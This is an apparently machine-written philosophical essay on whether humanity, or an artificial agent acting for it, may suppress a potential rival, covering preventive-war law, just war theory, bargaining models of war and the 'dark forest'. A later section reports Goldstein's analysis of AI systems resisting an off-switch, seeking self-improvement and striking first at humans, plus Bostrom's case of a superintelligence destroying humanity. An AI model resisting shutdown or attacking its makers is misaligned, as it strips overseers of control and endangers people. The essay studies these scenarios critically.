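# May humanity's agent suppress beings that could later become its rivals?

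## The question and the distinctions it needs

Preventive force is force used against a harm that someone expects but that is neither under way nor imminent. Rulers have used it against neighbours whose growing strength alarmed them, and philosophers, lawyers and strategists have long disputed whether they may do so. Most of that dispute concerns war between states, but the same question arises about any beings that might one day become too powerful for humanity to resist, such as civilizations on other planets or artificial minds. A potential rival is a being or civilization that poses no threat to humanity now but might gain the power, and perhaps the will, to threaten it later. Humanity's agent is whoever acts on humanity's behalf in dealing with a potential rival, whether a government, a coalition or an artificial system.

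The moral question is whether humanity's agent may suppress a potential rival, that is, use force or coercion to stop it from gaining power.

### The young civilization

In a hypothetical case, humanity's agent acts for 10 billion humans and comes across a peaceful civilization of 1 billion persons that could match human power in two centuries. The agent estimates a 5% chance that this civilization would then destroy humanity. The agent can help the civilization, leave it alone, hold it back or destroy it.

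"Persons" here means beings whose lives matter as human lives do. For some artificial minds, that claim would be in doubt and would need a separate argument. The case also takes the 5% as given, which no real decision-maker could do.

### Preventive force, preemptive force and the law

If humanity's agent struck the young civilization today, it would be using preventive rather than preemptive force. Force is preemptive when it answers an imminent attack, as when a defender strikes an army that has massed at the border but not yet crossed. *The Preventive Use of Force* (Buchanan and Keohane 2004) draws the same line, counting as preventive any military action in anticipation of harm "neither presently occurring nor imminent".

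The moral philosopher McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, points out that all defence is against future harm, since nobody can ward off a harm already suffered. He considers one possible explanation of why imminence matters, which is that it is evidence that harm is very probable. A more distant threat leaves the attacker time to reconsider and others time to try something milder. But a remote danger can be more probable than an imminent one, or so much larger that the expected harm (its size multiplied by its probability) is greater. In the case of the young civilization, the danger is about as remote as it could be, and the harm in question is about as large as it could be.

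International law developed around this boundary. In December 1837 Canadian militiamen crossed into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamboat that had been carrying volunteers and supplies to rebels against British rule. In the dispute that followed, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster demanded that Britain show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still call this the *Caroline* standard, and the Nuremberg tribunal reaffirmed it after the Second World War.

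The wording of the UN Charter looks stricter. Article 51 preserves a state's right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. Many lawyers read those words literally and conclude that even preemptive force is illegal. Others believe that the older customary right survived the Charter. By contrast, McMahan regards the illegality of preventive war as uncontroversial.

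The United States challenged this settlement in September 2002, in a chapter of its National Security Strategy titled *V. Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us*. The Bush administration argued that deterrence would fail against terrorists who sought martyrdom and had no state to lose. The country therefore had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to its new enemies, and to act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". The administration called this preemption. In *Preventive Wars, Just War Principles, and the United Nations*, Lango (2005) finds the word misleading and uses "preventive" instead. McMahan is blunter, and sees a claim to preventive force under a less contentious name. In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, claiming self-defence.

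Lango thinks preventive force can be lawful in one case, when the Security Council authorizes it. The Charter empowers the council to respond to a "threat to the peace" as well as to a breach of it, and he takes this to cover preventive military action. The Charter gives no such power to a state acting alone.

This law shows how much anticipatory violence states have been willing to allow one another after long experience of both using and suffering it. None of it binds humanity's agent in its dealings with the young civilization, because no council has jurisdiction over another planet.

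### Dangerous, hostile or merely strong

The 5% lumps together the power to destroy humanity and a decision to use it. The young civilization may well acquire that power, but nobody in it has decided to use it, and perhaps nobody ever will.

McMahan's Future Killer Case is an example of danger without intention. Doctors find that a five-year-old boy has a rare combination of genes, and that people with these genes have a more than 99% chance of becoming serial killers even after the best available treatment. The boy torments animals and bullies his playmates, but he has committed no crime. McMahan also describes an enemy who knows that you will soon be paralysed and has planned in his diary how he will kill you in hospital. This man might be less likely than the boy to kill anyone, since he may lose his nerve or fail, but unlike the boy, he has chosen to be a danger.

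Capacity can also be dangerous when nobody is hostile. Lango argues that a state's mere possession of weapons of mass destruction threatens the peace, even if the state has no apparent aggressive intentions, because of what could happen by accident or without authority. He supposes that each state with biological weapons runs a 1% risk of causing a plague unintentionally. With ten such states the chance of at least one plague is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%; with thirty it is about 26%. The 1% is conjecture, and the calculation assumes independent risks, but on any plausible figures more holders mean more risk, whatever they intend. Lango is writing about states that have such weapons or are trying to get them. The case against the young civilization is much weaker, because the most anyone can say is that it may some day be able to build them.

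The question also requires distinguishing competitors from aggressors. A competitor wants some of what humanity wants, such as territory, resources or influence, and may get it by fair means. Humanity would then be worse off, perhaps much worse off, but would not have been wronged. An aggressor attacks without just cause, or prepares to. Policy does not always distinguish the two. The broadcaster RFE/RL (2002) reported that the new American strategy aimed to rule out any future challenge to the country's military superiority, partly in order "to prevent the rise of hostile rivals". Taken literally, that aim would require stopping another country from approaching military parity, whatever its intentions. The young civilization would become humanity's competitor simply by catching up, and the 5% is the chance that it would turn out to be an aggressor.

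### The measures, in order of severity

Humanity's agent could take a range of measures between helping the young civilization and killing everyone in it. They run roughly as follows, from mildest to most severe.

1. Refusing help: it keeps its science and technology to itself, and the civilization develops at its own pace.
2. Blocking others' help: it also stops third parties from supplying what it has withheld.
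3. Confinement: it bars the civilization from expanding beyond a boundary, such as its home planet.
4. Sabotage: it wrecks particular projects, such as a reactor or a launch site, that would bring the civilization closer to parity.
5. Disarmament: it removes the civilization's weapons and its means of making more, and keeps watch to see that neither returns.
6. Destruction: it kills the civilization's members, or enough of them that the civilization ends.

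Everything from confinement onward is suppression, but refusing help is not. Blocking others' help is hard to classify because it never touches the young civilization directly but may well require threats or force against someone else. The order is only rough, since a measure's duration and side effects matter as well as its type. For example, one act of sabotage that kills nobody could easily do a people less harm than two centuries of confinement.

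### Liability, necessity and proportionality

Harming people usually violates their rights, so a defence of any of the harsher measures has to explain why those rights don't rule out the measure in this case.

One explanation is liability. A person is liable to a harm when, through his own conduct, he has lost the right not to suffer it for a certain purpose. A gunman who opens fire on a crowd is liable to the force needed to stop him, so shooting him for that purpose does not wrong him. This does not make him liable to every harm; a surgeon, for example, may not take his kidneys.

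A necessity justification, also called lesser evil, applies to people who keep their rights. It holds that one may harm them all the same if this averts a much greater harm. The victim then has a complaint that a liable person lacks, and McMahan thinks that if society may lock up the boy in the Future Killer Case, it owes him compensation that it would not owe to a convict. (Writers on war also use "necessity" for the separate condition that no milder measure would work.)

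Proportionality requires that the harm done not be excessive relative to the harm averted, after discounting the harm averted for the chance that it would never have happened. It limits force against both the liable and the innocent. McMahan would perhaps accept lifelong quarantine for the boy, but he would not accept killing him merely because it would give somewhat surer protection.

On the facts given, the members of the young civilization have done nothing that would obviously make them liable to attack. A case for suppressing them therefore seems to need a necessity justification, based on a probability of only 5%, compared with 99% for McMahan's boy. The harm to be weighed against that probability is also vastly greater.

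### Why the question arises for an artificial agent

A government that discovered the young civilization could debate what to do after finding it, but people who build an artificial agent have to choose beforehand what standard it will follow, even if they let it work out what that standard requires.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed this choice in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than humans. One option he considered, moral rightness, is to have the machine find out what is objectively right and do that. This option depends on moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion. KatjaGrace (2015) notes in *Superintelligence 24* that the designers could give the machine something else to do if it found realism to be false, and that the outcome might be terrible for humans. In Bostrom's example, which Häggström (2014)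 quotes in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, the right act is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine might then turn the whole accessible universe into matter arranged to have pleasant experiences, and everyone would die because human brains are an inefficient way of producing pleasure.

Bostrom's less demanding option, moral permissibility, has the machine do what humanity would want, as long as that is morally permissible. "What humanity would want" is shorthand for AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition. Arbital's reference page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* defines this as roughly what existing humans would want if they knew everything the machine knew, could think as fast as it could and understood themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would want the same things.

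Outsiders have no say in that. The young civilization's interests count only as far as humans, on reflection, would care about them, and humans who fear for their survival might well want to suppress a potential rival. Only the limit on what is permissible can then give the machine a reason to refuse, so the limit must determine what the machine may do to outsiders for humanity's sake.

If a machine may do only what is morally permissible, how far it can favor humanity's interests depends on which morality is correct. On the pleasure-maximizing theory, only the best available act is permissible, so the machine would still have to convert the universe into whatever produces the most pleasure. Many other moral theories include a prerogative, which permits people to give their own interests, or those of their group, more weight than an impartial view would. Bostrom was drawn to something similar.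 Even if the pleasure theory were true, he was inclined to keep the Milky Way for humans and animals and use the other hundred billion galaxies to maximize pleasure. He conceded that this would mean not always putting permissibility first, but he thought it consistent with placing great weight on morality.

Häggström shares the inclination but denies that it is consistent with any such thing. What happens in the other galaxies is the same either way, so the choice must be judged by what happens in this one, where perhaps 10²⁴ beings would thrive in place of 10⁴⁵ happier ones. He suggests that excusing the loss because it is a small fraction of the total is like excusing a murder because more than 7 billion other people are still alive.

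This is a good objection to reasoning by fractions, but its bearing on prerogatives is less clear, because most of the losers in Häggström's comparison are beings who would never exist. The young civilization consists of a billion persons who are already alive, and a prerogative that let humans keep one galaxy for themselves might not permit them to kill or confine the people they found there.

A machine bound by moral permissibility would have to choose among at least five positions on this question. Strategists have argued that attacking a rising rival early can be rational, because the rival cannot commit itself to keeping today's bargains once it is stronger. McMahan holds that liability to attack depends on responsibility for an unjust threat. Those who accept necessity justifications believe that a grave enough danger can make it permissible to harm the innocent as well. Buchanan and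 Keohane would allow preventive force only under public rules and the scrutiny of outside judges, rather than leave the decision to the party that feels threatened. Others distinguish doing harm from allowing it, so that humanity's agent may refuse to help a potential rival grow but may not suppress it.

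## The case for striking a rising rival early

Alberico Gentili, an Italian Protestant who taught law at Oxford, defended early war against rising powers in *De Jure Belli* (1598), long before strategists put the problem into equations. He allowed a ruler to go to war out of expediency as well as necessity, which included fear of an attack that nobody had yet begun. A danger is easiest to deal with while it is small, and a ruler who waits for proof may get it too late to act. Gentili wanted other states to resist the Ottomans and Spain before either grew too strong. He did require good grounds for the fear, not just suspicion.

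The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius rejected the case for striking a rising rival early in *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625). He held that the mere possibility of being attacked gives nobody a right to attack. Human life is never completely secure, he argued, and people must rely on Providence and on harmless precautions against uncertain dangers. A neighbour's growing strength might make it prudent for a ruler to fight if he already had a just cause for war, but it could not supply that cause.

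Immanuel Kant defended early attack in one work and rejected it in another. In section 56 of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he held that in a state of nature, where states have no common judge, a state that grows menacingly by acquiring territory wrongs its weaker neighbour merely by doing so, and the neighbour may attack. Yet two years earlier, in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, he had denied that small states may jointly attack a large one merely because it has become formidable. If they announced such a policy, he reasoned, the large state would strike first, and they would have brought on the evil they feared. In any case, section 56 gives the right to attack to the weaker party. Humanity is much stronger than the young civilization today, so on Kant's account the young civilization would have the better claim to be afraid.

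*What's Wrong with Preventive War?* (2005) defends the permissive side of this tradition. It argues that preventive war can be just if it is necessary and proportionate, and that only the Security Council's authority stops a modern state from waging one alone. If the council proved wholly ineffective, the right would return to individual states. Humanity's agent answers to no council, so this reasoning seems to leave it with the older, wider permission. Jonathan Barnes, a historian of philosophy, thinks the proper response to a threat is to mobilize and keep watch, because that guards against the danger and leaves room for peace. The article replies that this rules out war only where keeping watch would be enough.

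Gentili could point to the ambitions of sultans and kings as a reason to strike a rising rival early. Modern strategists give a reason that does not depend on ambition, so it applies even to a neighbour who plans no harm.

### A promise the stronger side can break

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should usually be a peaceful settlement that both would prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon built a model around this idea in 1995, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein gives a simple version in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a fraction d of the prize and the winner takes the rest. A wins with probability p, so fighting is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. With even odds and a fifth of the prize destroyed, each side can expect 0.4 from war, so both would prefer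 any peaceful division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. The width of that range is always d, the fraction of the prize that war would destroy.

Wars can still happen because the two sides disagree about p. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts A's chance at 0.3, A expects 0.64 from fighting and B expects 0.56. Those add up to more than the whole prize, so no division can satisfy both. Better information would remove this cause of war, but it would not remove a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them cannot bind itself to keep it once it is stronger. Fearon also described this second cause of war, and the political scientist Robert Powell developed it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

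Suppose the two sides have to divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and whoever wins a war in the first period keeps the prize in the second as well. One side is declining and would win a war with probability 0.9 now but only 0.3 later. War destroys 20% of the prize in both periods. If the declining side attacks now, it can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44.

If the declining side keeps the peace, the most it can get in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. By the second period the rising side is stronger and has no reason to offer more than the declining side could expect from fighting then, which is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The declining side can therefore count on at most 1.24 from peace, which is less than it can expect from attacking.

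| Share of the prize that war destroys | Attack now | Best credible peace | Better for the declining side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.44 | 1.24 | Attack |
| 40% | 1.08 | 1.18 | Peace |

The break-even point is one third. If war would destroy more than that, the declining side does better to accept its decline.

If war destroys 20% of the total, both sides lose by failing to agree. Peace leaves 2 to share, while war leaves 1.6, of which the rising side can expect 0.16 and the declining side 1.44. Both would do better if the rising side gave up the whole prize now and half of it later, which would be worth 1.5 to the declining side. But the declining side cannot trust the promise about the later prize. In the second period, the rising side can offer 0.24 instead of 0.5, and the declining side can do no better than accept. The declining side foresees this, so it expects only 1.24 from peace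 and attacks.

Neither side in this argument hates the other. The rising side may be sincere in its promise, and the declining side may know it. This makes the argument especially uncomfortable in the case of the young civilization, because its peaceful members would be promising on behalf of people who will be born two centuries from now and will have the power to do as they like.

This result depends on the example's assumption that the rising side has all the bargaining power in the second period. If the declining side could instead secure the most its opponent would concede to avoid a war, it would get 0.44, and peace would be worth 1.44, the same as attacking. The result also depends on the size and certainty of the shift. If the declining side's chance of winning fell only from 0.9 to 0.7, peace would be worth 1.56. If the declining side thought the original shift had only a 50% chance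 of happening, it could expect 0.48 in the second period, and peace would be worth 1.48, slightly more than attacking.

Goldstein collects similar qualifications from research on war. The political scientist Jack Levy found that the motive for preventive war is much weaker when the rising side is unlikely to overtake the leading one, and that leaders treat the speed of a shift as a sign of how far it will go. A rising power that is content with the status quo, for instance because it trades profitably with the leader, has less reason to demand new terms. Fearon later argued that if power shifts continuously rather than in jumps, rational parties may be able to keep avoiding war through bargaining. A civilization that takes two centuries to catch up might well be such a case, because humanity would lose only a little ground at a time and perhaps no single loss would be worth a war.

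### The dark forest

Between civilizations on different planets, both causes of war could operate at once. The best-known version of this argument comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008). The character Ye Wenjie starts from the premises that every civilization wants above all to survive, and that civilizations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. Mind Matters (2021) quotes a summary of her two further ideas, chains of suspicion and technological explosion. A chain of suspicion arises because even a benevolent civilization cannot tell whether a distant one is benevolent, or whether the distant one believes the first is benevolent, and so on without end. A technological explosion is a burst of progress that could turn a harmless neighbour into a superior one before the two could exchange messages. Even a civilization that wishes nobody harm may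 therefore attack first, or at least keep quiet. If all civilizations reason this way, the galaxy is silent because they are hiding from one another, like frightened hunters in a forest.

A civilization could have reason to strike a rising rival without being malicious. Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, argues that whatever an alien civilization ultimately wants, it will want to preserve itself and acquire resources, since these help with almost any goal. A rival's technological growth could also look very sudden to some observers. Humans went from hunting and gathering to launching the Voyager probes in about 10,000 years. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers travellers moving so close to the speed of light that their clocks run 10,000 times slower than ours. As they travelled towards Earth, they would see that whole history in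 less than a year. The paper argues that this gives civilizations a strong motive to hide, or to send out probes to neutralize others before they become dangerous.

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) argue in *A Game of Stars* that the two sides could not talk to each other, at least by radio. They rely on an influential view in the philosophy of language that words get their meaning from how they are used in context. A linguist who lands among strangers can learn their language by pointing, asking, getting it wrong and being corrected. Signals that take decades or centuries each way carry no context and don't allow this kind of exchange. They conclude that if neither side can convey a peaceful intention, fear may drive both into a Hobbesian trap, in which each strikes because it fears the other will.

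Some invented payoffs illustrate the trap. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each side, striking a neighbour who holds back is worth 3, an exchange of strikes is worth 1, and holding back but being struck is worth −10. Each side does best by holding back if the other does too, so neither gains from aggression itself. But if q is the probability that the other side will hold back, the expected payoff is 4q − 10(1 − q) for restraint and 3q + (1 − q) for striking, so restraint is better only when q exceeds 11/12. Each side must therefore be about 92% sure that a stranger it cannot talk to will hold back. The required confidence rises as the outcome of misplaced trust gets worse.

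In a 2023 paper summarized in the blog post *Place Your Bets* (2023), Steven Firth argues that this reasoning builds in too much risk aversion. He thinks we would know a good deal about any aliens we met. They would have evolved in the same physical universe, their technology must have required cooperation, and if they could cross interstellar space, they had probably survived serious crises at home. He thinks cooperation is the better bet because both sides could learn so much from each other, and that the aliens would probably see this too. These are reasons for a higher q, but no one knows whether they raise it above 92%. Firth also assumes that the two sides can communicate, which Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis dispute.

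Jebari himself has since found a possible way out of this trap. In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) argue that if humanity discovered one civilization nearby, there would probably be many more that it had not discovered. That nobody has attacked us in such a crowded galaxy suggests that something keeps civilizations from attacking one another. If both sides draw that inference, neither expects an attack, so neither is driven to strike first out of fear. The argument is hopeful, but it is too weak to risk humanity's survival on because it does not identify what restrains them.

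The young civilization and humanity are not in a Hobbesian trap, at least not yet. The trap requires that both sides be able to strike now, and the young civilization cannot reach us. Humanity's agent has two centuries to visit, learn the language and find out what these people are like. The commitment problem remains, and talking does less to solve it because the doubt is about people who do not exist yet.

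### What the attacker has to fear

During the Cold War, two hostile powers could destroy each other, but neither struck first, at least partly because each expected the other to hit back. Gwern's essay *Colder Wars* argues that this kind of deterrence would not work in space. He lists four features that made a first strike tempting in the early nuclear age: it could come from everywhere at once, each blow was devastating, nobody could block it, and the victim had too little warning to respond. An attacker who redirects asteroids or small moons would have all four advantages to a greater degree.

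Deterrence also depends on knowing whom to punish. Investigators can trace a nuclear weapon to its maker by the satellite record of its launch or the isotopes in its fallout. But an asteroid from the victim's own outer solar system carries no such signature, and an attacker could steal one from a third party's system so that the victim retaliates against the wrong neighbour.

Gwern's subtitle says that preemptive strikes are all but guaranteed. In the body of the essay, however, he concedes that planets make good fortresses, with deep rock for armour and oceans to absorb heat, and that telescopes linked to a very large laser would probably defeat any plausible fleet. He admits it is unclear whether they would also defeat an asteroid that carried its own lasers, but then argues as if they would not. These concessions mean he cannot claim that an attack is nearly certain, though they do not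 affect the argument about blame.

Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, draws the opposite lesson from the same history. In 1954 a study group working for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a proposal to provoke war with the Soviet Union before it could build enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the American mainland. The reasoning was that a war with any chance of happening would happen eventually, and that a later war would be worse because the arsenals would be larger.

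Korhonen is too generous in calling this logic mathematically sound, because war becomes certain only if the yearly risk does not shrink towards zero. If the risk began at 1% a year and halved every decade, the chance that war would ever come would be about 18%. But the advocates of preventive war lost the debate for other reasons. Even some generals had moral qualms, and an attack was politically impossible. After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, any attack would also almost certainly have led to retaliation, and losing even one city would have been a disaster.

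He thinks an interstellar attacker would face the same difficulty in a worse form. A civilization is worth attacking only if it could threaten the attacker, and then it may also hit back. To go unpunished, the attacker must identify all the essential targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and be right that no third civilization is able and willing to intervene. If the attacker is 95% sure of each condition, the chance of punishment is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. At 90% each, it is 34%. The calculation assumes the four conditions are independent, and the confidence levels are only illustrative.

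Small weapons could inflict the punishment. By Korhonen's figures, one tonne of spacecraft travelling at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the world's nuclear stockpile. He also suggests that a threat to destroy between 1% and 10% of what an attacker has might be enough to deter it. He bases this range on what strategists consider sufficient between the United States and Russia.

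Distance also makes an early strike harder. Even if the galaxy held a million evenly spread civilizations, neighbours would be about 200 light-years apart, so an attacker's information would be at least 400 years old by the time its weapons arrived. If humanity's agent saw a young civilization at that distance as it was two centuries before reaching parity, a strike based on that sighting would land about two centuries after parity, when the civilization could retaliate.

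An early strike could also leave survivors. Korhonen says that 5,000 of them, increasing by 1% a year, could repopulate the Earth to 7 billion in little more than 700 years. At that rate it would take about 1,400 years, but his point stands, because even that is a short time for a civilization that struck to make itself permanently safe. Any witnesses to the strike would know that the attacker destroys strangers without provocation, and might decide to act against it before it attacked them. Korhonen adds that the most likely witnesses are the victim's own colonies or the attacker's.

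These are strong arguments against attacking a distant civilization. They are weaker when the attacker is already close to the young civilization, can see what is there and has far better weapons. Such an agent might reasonably claim to be 99% sure on each of Korhonen's four points, which would reduce the chance of punishment to about 4%. That is only slightly less than the 5% chance of destruction the strike was meant to remove, although retaliation might destroy a city or a planet rather than all of humanity. But the strike would also give any survivors, who are peaceful today, a strong reason to become hostile.

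The strength of these arguments also depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage over great distances. On known physics, this seems to depend on how widely the target has spread. A laser beam gives no warning, but it must be aimed at where the target will be when it arrives. Attackers in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, would see us as we were 2.5 million years ago, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to reach us. They could predict a star's position over those 5 million years, but not the position of a habitat that changes course at random.

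Guided projectiles can correct their aim as they approach. But even if they traveled at nine tenths of the speed of light, a defender who saw the launch would have more than 250,000 years to prepare and would only need to nudge them off course. An invading fleet has to brake, which reveals its approach. This assumes that nobody finds a way to hide such weapons or to send too many to stop. If that assumption holds, an old civilization scattered over many moving habitats would be very hard to destroy, while one living on a single planet would be easy to destroy.

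The young civilization is vulnerable only until it scatters, which gives humanity's agent a reason to hurry. But humanity could scatter too. If scattered civilizations are nearly impossible to destroy, a rival at parity could not easily carry out the attack the agent fears, and humanity could get most of the safety it wants by moving some of its own people rather than killing anyone else's.

### Artificial rivals

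Artificial minds would be much closer than aliens, and some people expect them to catch up in years rather than centuries. Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AI systems that can reason strategically, have goals that conflict with humanity's and are about as powerful as humanity. A much weaker system would pose little danger, and a much stronger one would not need to bargain. He argues that war between such systems and humans is a serious possibility even if both act rationally.

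Part of the trouble is that nobody knows how to turn a system's test score into a chance of winning a war, and there have been no wars between humans and machines to learn from. Humans may also be slow to accept that they can bargain with a machine at all, which in the model means they would put their own chance of victory at 1.

The shift in power could be even larger. Developers have found that performance improves predictably as they add data and computing power. Some abilities have appeared abruptly as models grew, and AI systems may speed up the development of their successors. Goldstein considers the abrupt changes the most dangerous, because Fearon's hope of bargaining through a power shift depended on the shift being gradual.

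Some bargains would change the balance of power. Humans might want AI systems to accept an off-switch, and the systems might want permission to improve themselves. Compromise is hard because accepting an off-switch weakens a system in every later negotiation, while even a limited right to improve itself strengthens it. Fearon gave the Golan Heights as an example of the same problem between states, since whoever holds the high ground can use it to win the next dispute.

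Goldstein is also concerned with how far a war would go once it began. Human enemies sometimes limit their wars by respecting obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians, partly to protect their own people. AI systems may have no cities or civilians of their own to protect, so they may lack this reason to spare ours.

In this account humanity is the declining side, so it has an incentive to strike early. But a rising power that expects an attack has a reason to strike first, and an AI system that can follow this argument could predict what its makers were likely to do. Goldstein predicts trouble but does not recommend a strike. He mostly proposes ways to make peace credible. Humans could measure AI capabilities better, cap their growth, give AI systems a place in democratic institutions, or even set aside a territory for them (he mentions Antarctica)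 so that the two sides would have a border to respect.

He also cites *AI Rights for Human Safety*, his 2024 paper with the legal scholar Peter Salib, which proposes giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts. These rights would make trade possible, and trading partners have more to lose from a war. In the worked example, attacking beat peace by 0.20, so the reason to attack would disappear if trade added more than that to what the declining side could expect from peace. AI systems would also have less cause to strike first if humans could not simply take what the systems had earned. The proposal would weaken once AI systems became the stronger party, because human courts could not then make them honour a contract. Peace would last only while they gained more from trading with humans than from taking what humans had.

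Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider the problem as it arises between states and ask how the rising one could make its promises believable. If the United States seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI, its adversaries might attack to prevent that. The United States would therefore have reason to show convincingly that it would not use that power to threaten their survival.

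A rising rival could commit itself to restraint, for example by making public promises that would be embarrassing to break. Patell and Guest see two obstacles. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty large enough to matter to a country today may be trivial once the country is dominant, so an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it no longer had to. The second, the type shift problem, is that a government may be sincere now but later have different leaders or wishes. They therefore also consider foreclosure guarantees, which would make the feared act extremely difficult or impossible instead of only penalizing it.

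They think full reassurance would be very hard to give if everyone were certain that the United States was about to gain such power alone. But real adversaries would doubt whether AI can confer that much power, whether the United States was on course to get it, and whether it would want to use it against them. Given those doubts, a partial guarantee might be enough to prevent an attack. A partial guarantee is also enough in the two-period example, where a binding promise to the declining side of any share of the later prize above 0.44, rather than a full half, would have kept the peace.

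Both obstacles would be severe for the young civilization. The people who made the promise would be long dead when it had to be kept, and their descendants would have powers that they never had. A foreclosure guarantee might still work if the young civilization agreed to give up a particular weapon, or to let humanity keep a defence that it could not overcome. That would be much better for it than being bombed, though an agreement made under the threat of bombing would not be entirely voluntary.

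States may feel the same pressure towards one another long before any AI system becomes a rival itself. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a race between the United States and China could make each afraid of being suddenly overtaken. Some analysts worry that a superintelligent system could find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. Fearon doubts this, arguing that the rival could take countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But Rendall and his co-authors point out that a government can be quick to attack in a crisis because it fears a danger that was never real.

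### From a rational strike to a permissible one

In the two-period example, attacking is worth 1.44 to the declining side, and the best credible peace is worth 1.24. Even if these numbers are right, they measure only the declining side's own expected gains. The destruction d is the fraction of the prize that the war ruins, so a war that killed a billion people without damaging anything the attacker wanted would have a d of zero, which would make attacking even more favourable in the model. The theory can still explain why wars happen. But if it were used to decide whether to start one, it could favour exterminating the young civilization because doing so would ruin little of the prize.

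A burglar whom a witness has recognized is in a similar position. Both would be better off if she promised never to go to the police and he let her live. Her promise would be sincere, but she cannot bind herself to keep it, and by tomorrow he will be unable to stop her from breaking it. Killing her may well be rational for him, but nobody would say it is permissible.

A defender of early force can fairly reply that the burglar has no right to the safety he is protecting, while humanity has every right to go on existing. This makes the case for striking stronger than the burglar's, but the added strength comes from a claim about what humanity may do to survive, and the bargaining model contains no such claim. In the model, losing influence to a fair competitor and being killed by an aggressor both count only as smaller shares of the prize. The declining side in the example goes to war for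 a larger share, although nobody is threatening its life.

If a favourable calculation were enough to make a strike permissible, the other side could justify a strike in the same way. A young civilization that understood the model could work out that humanity was likely to attack, and would then have its own case for attacking first. Because each side was permitted to strike, each would have more reason to fear the other. The philosopher David Luban has raised this danger as an objection to general permissions of this kind. The calculation also depends on forecasting who will be strong and what they will do, and governments have a mixed record of doing this.

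Grotius anticipated most of this. He granted that a neighbour's growth could make war expedient, but denied that expediency could make it just. Even *What's Wrong with Preventive War?*, which disagrees with him about preventive war, requires a strike to be necessary and proportionate, and showing that the attacker would benefit establishes neither condition. To derive Gentili's permission from Fearon's model, humanity's agent would need to show that what the descendants of a billion peaceful people might do either removes those people's claim not to be attacked or justifies overriding it.

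## The view that only those responsible for a threat may be attacked

About sixty years before Gentili defended early war, the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria argued that a state may fight only in response to a harm already inflicted. He reasoned, in a 1539 work that McMahan quotes, that a prince may not use the sword against his own subjects unless they have done wrong, and that he has no greater authority over foreigners. *The Second Relectio*, an English text of Vitoria's work on war, includes a section on whether one may kill innocent people from whom one fears future danger. Vitoria thought not, though he went on to ask whether an army might at least take innocents and children captive.

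If war is a kind of punishment, it may not be waged against those who have not yet done wrong, since nobody may punish a crime that has not yet happened. Part of the reason is that evidence is usually weak before the crime. But as McMahan (2007) points out in *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, some evidence predicts future crimes better than a single past crime does, and punishing people because of it would still be unjust. Only someone who has done wrong is liable to punishment, even if its sole purpose is to protect others. As McMahan reads him, Grotius allowed the victim of a criminal war not only to repel the attack but also to disarm the aggressor so that it cannot attack again. McMahan once defended a similar view and later came to doubt it. Even if it is correct, it would not permit humanity's agent to suppress the young civilization, which has not attacked anyone.

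Most modern writers think of just wars as defence. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that a first strike can be legitimate before an attack is imminent, if there is a "sufficient threat". This requires that the enemy clearly intends to do harm, that it is preparing actively enough to make the intention dangerous, and that waiting, or doing anything short of fighting, would greatly increase the risk. The young civilization might meet the last requirement, since humanity's lead over it will shrink for two centuries, but it does not intend to harm anyone and is not preparing to.

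Walzer's test sets out when a state may fight, but it does not explain why the soldiers the state would kill have lost their right to life. Walzer recognized this difficulty, writing that a state that strikes because of hostility it merely expects makes war on soldiers "engaged in entirely legitimate (non-threatening) activities". McMahan's theory of liability is an attempt to identify which people, if any, can lose that right before an attack.

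### Responsibility for a future attack

McMahan, in *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, considers four possible justifications for intentionally killing someone: he deserves it, he has consented to it, he is liable to it, or it is necessary to avert a greater evil. Desert and consent do not apply to preventive war, because nobody can deserve death for something he has not done, and soldiers going about their peacetime duties have not agreed to a surprise attack. McMahan doubts that necessity would often be enough, because an attacker must discount the feared harm for its uncertainty, and only a near-apocalyptic harm could then outweigh the certain deaths.

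That leaves liability. The obvious objection is that people become liable through what they have done or are doing, while a preventive war aims to avert future harm.

McMahan answers that a person can be responsible now for a danger that will come later. In his clearest example, a violent and jealous husband is holding his wife captive. In two days the army will send him abroad for a year, and she reasonably believes that her life is at serious risk before then. Killing him would be out of proportion to two days' captivity alone, but McMahan thinks she may kill him in his sleep, because the present wrong and the future threat count together. The present wrong must help put her in danger, so cheating on his taxes would not make him liable. Holding her captive does put her in danger, and it is also evidence of what he may do next.

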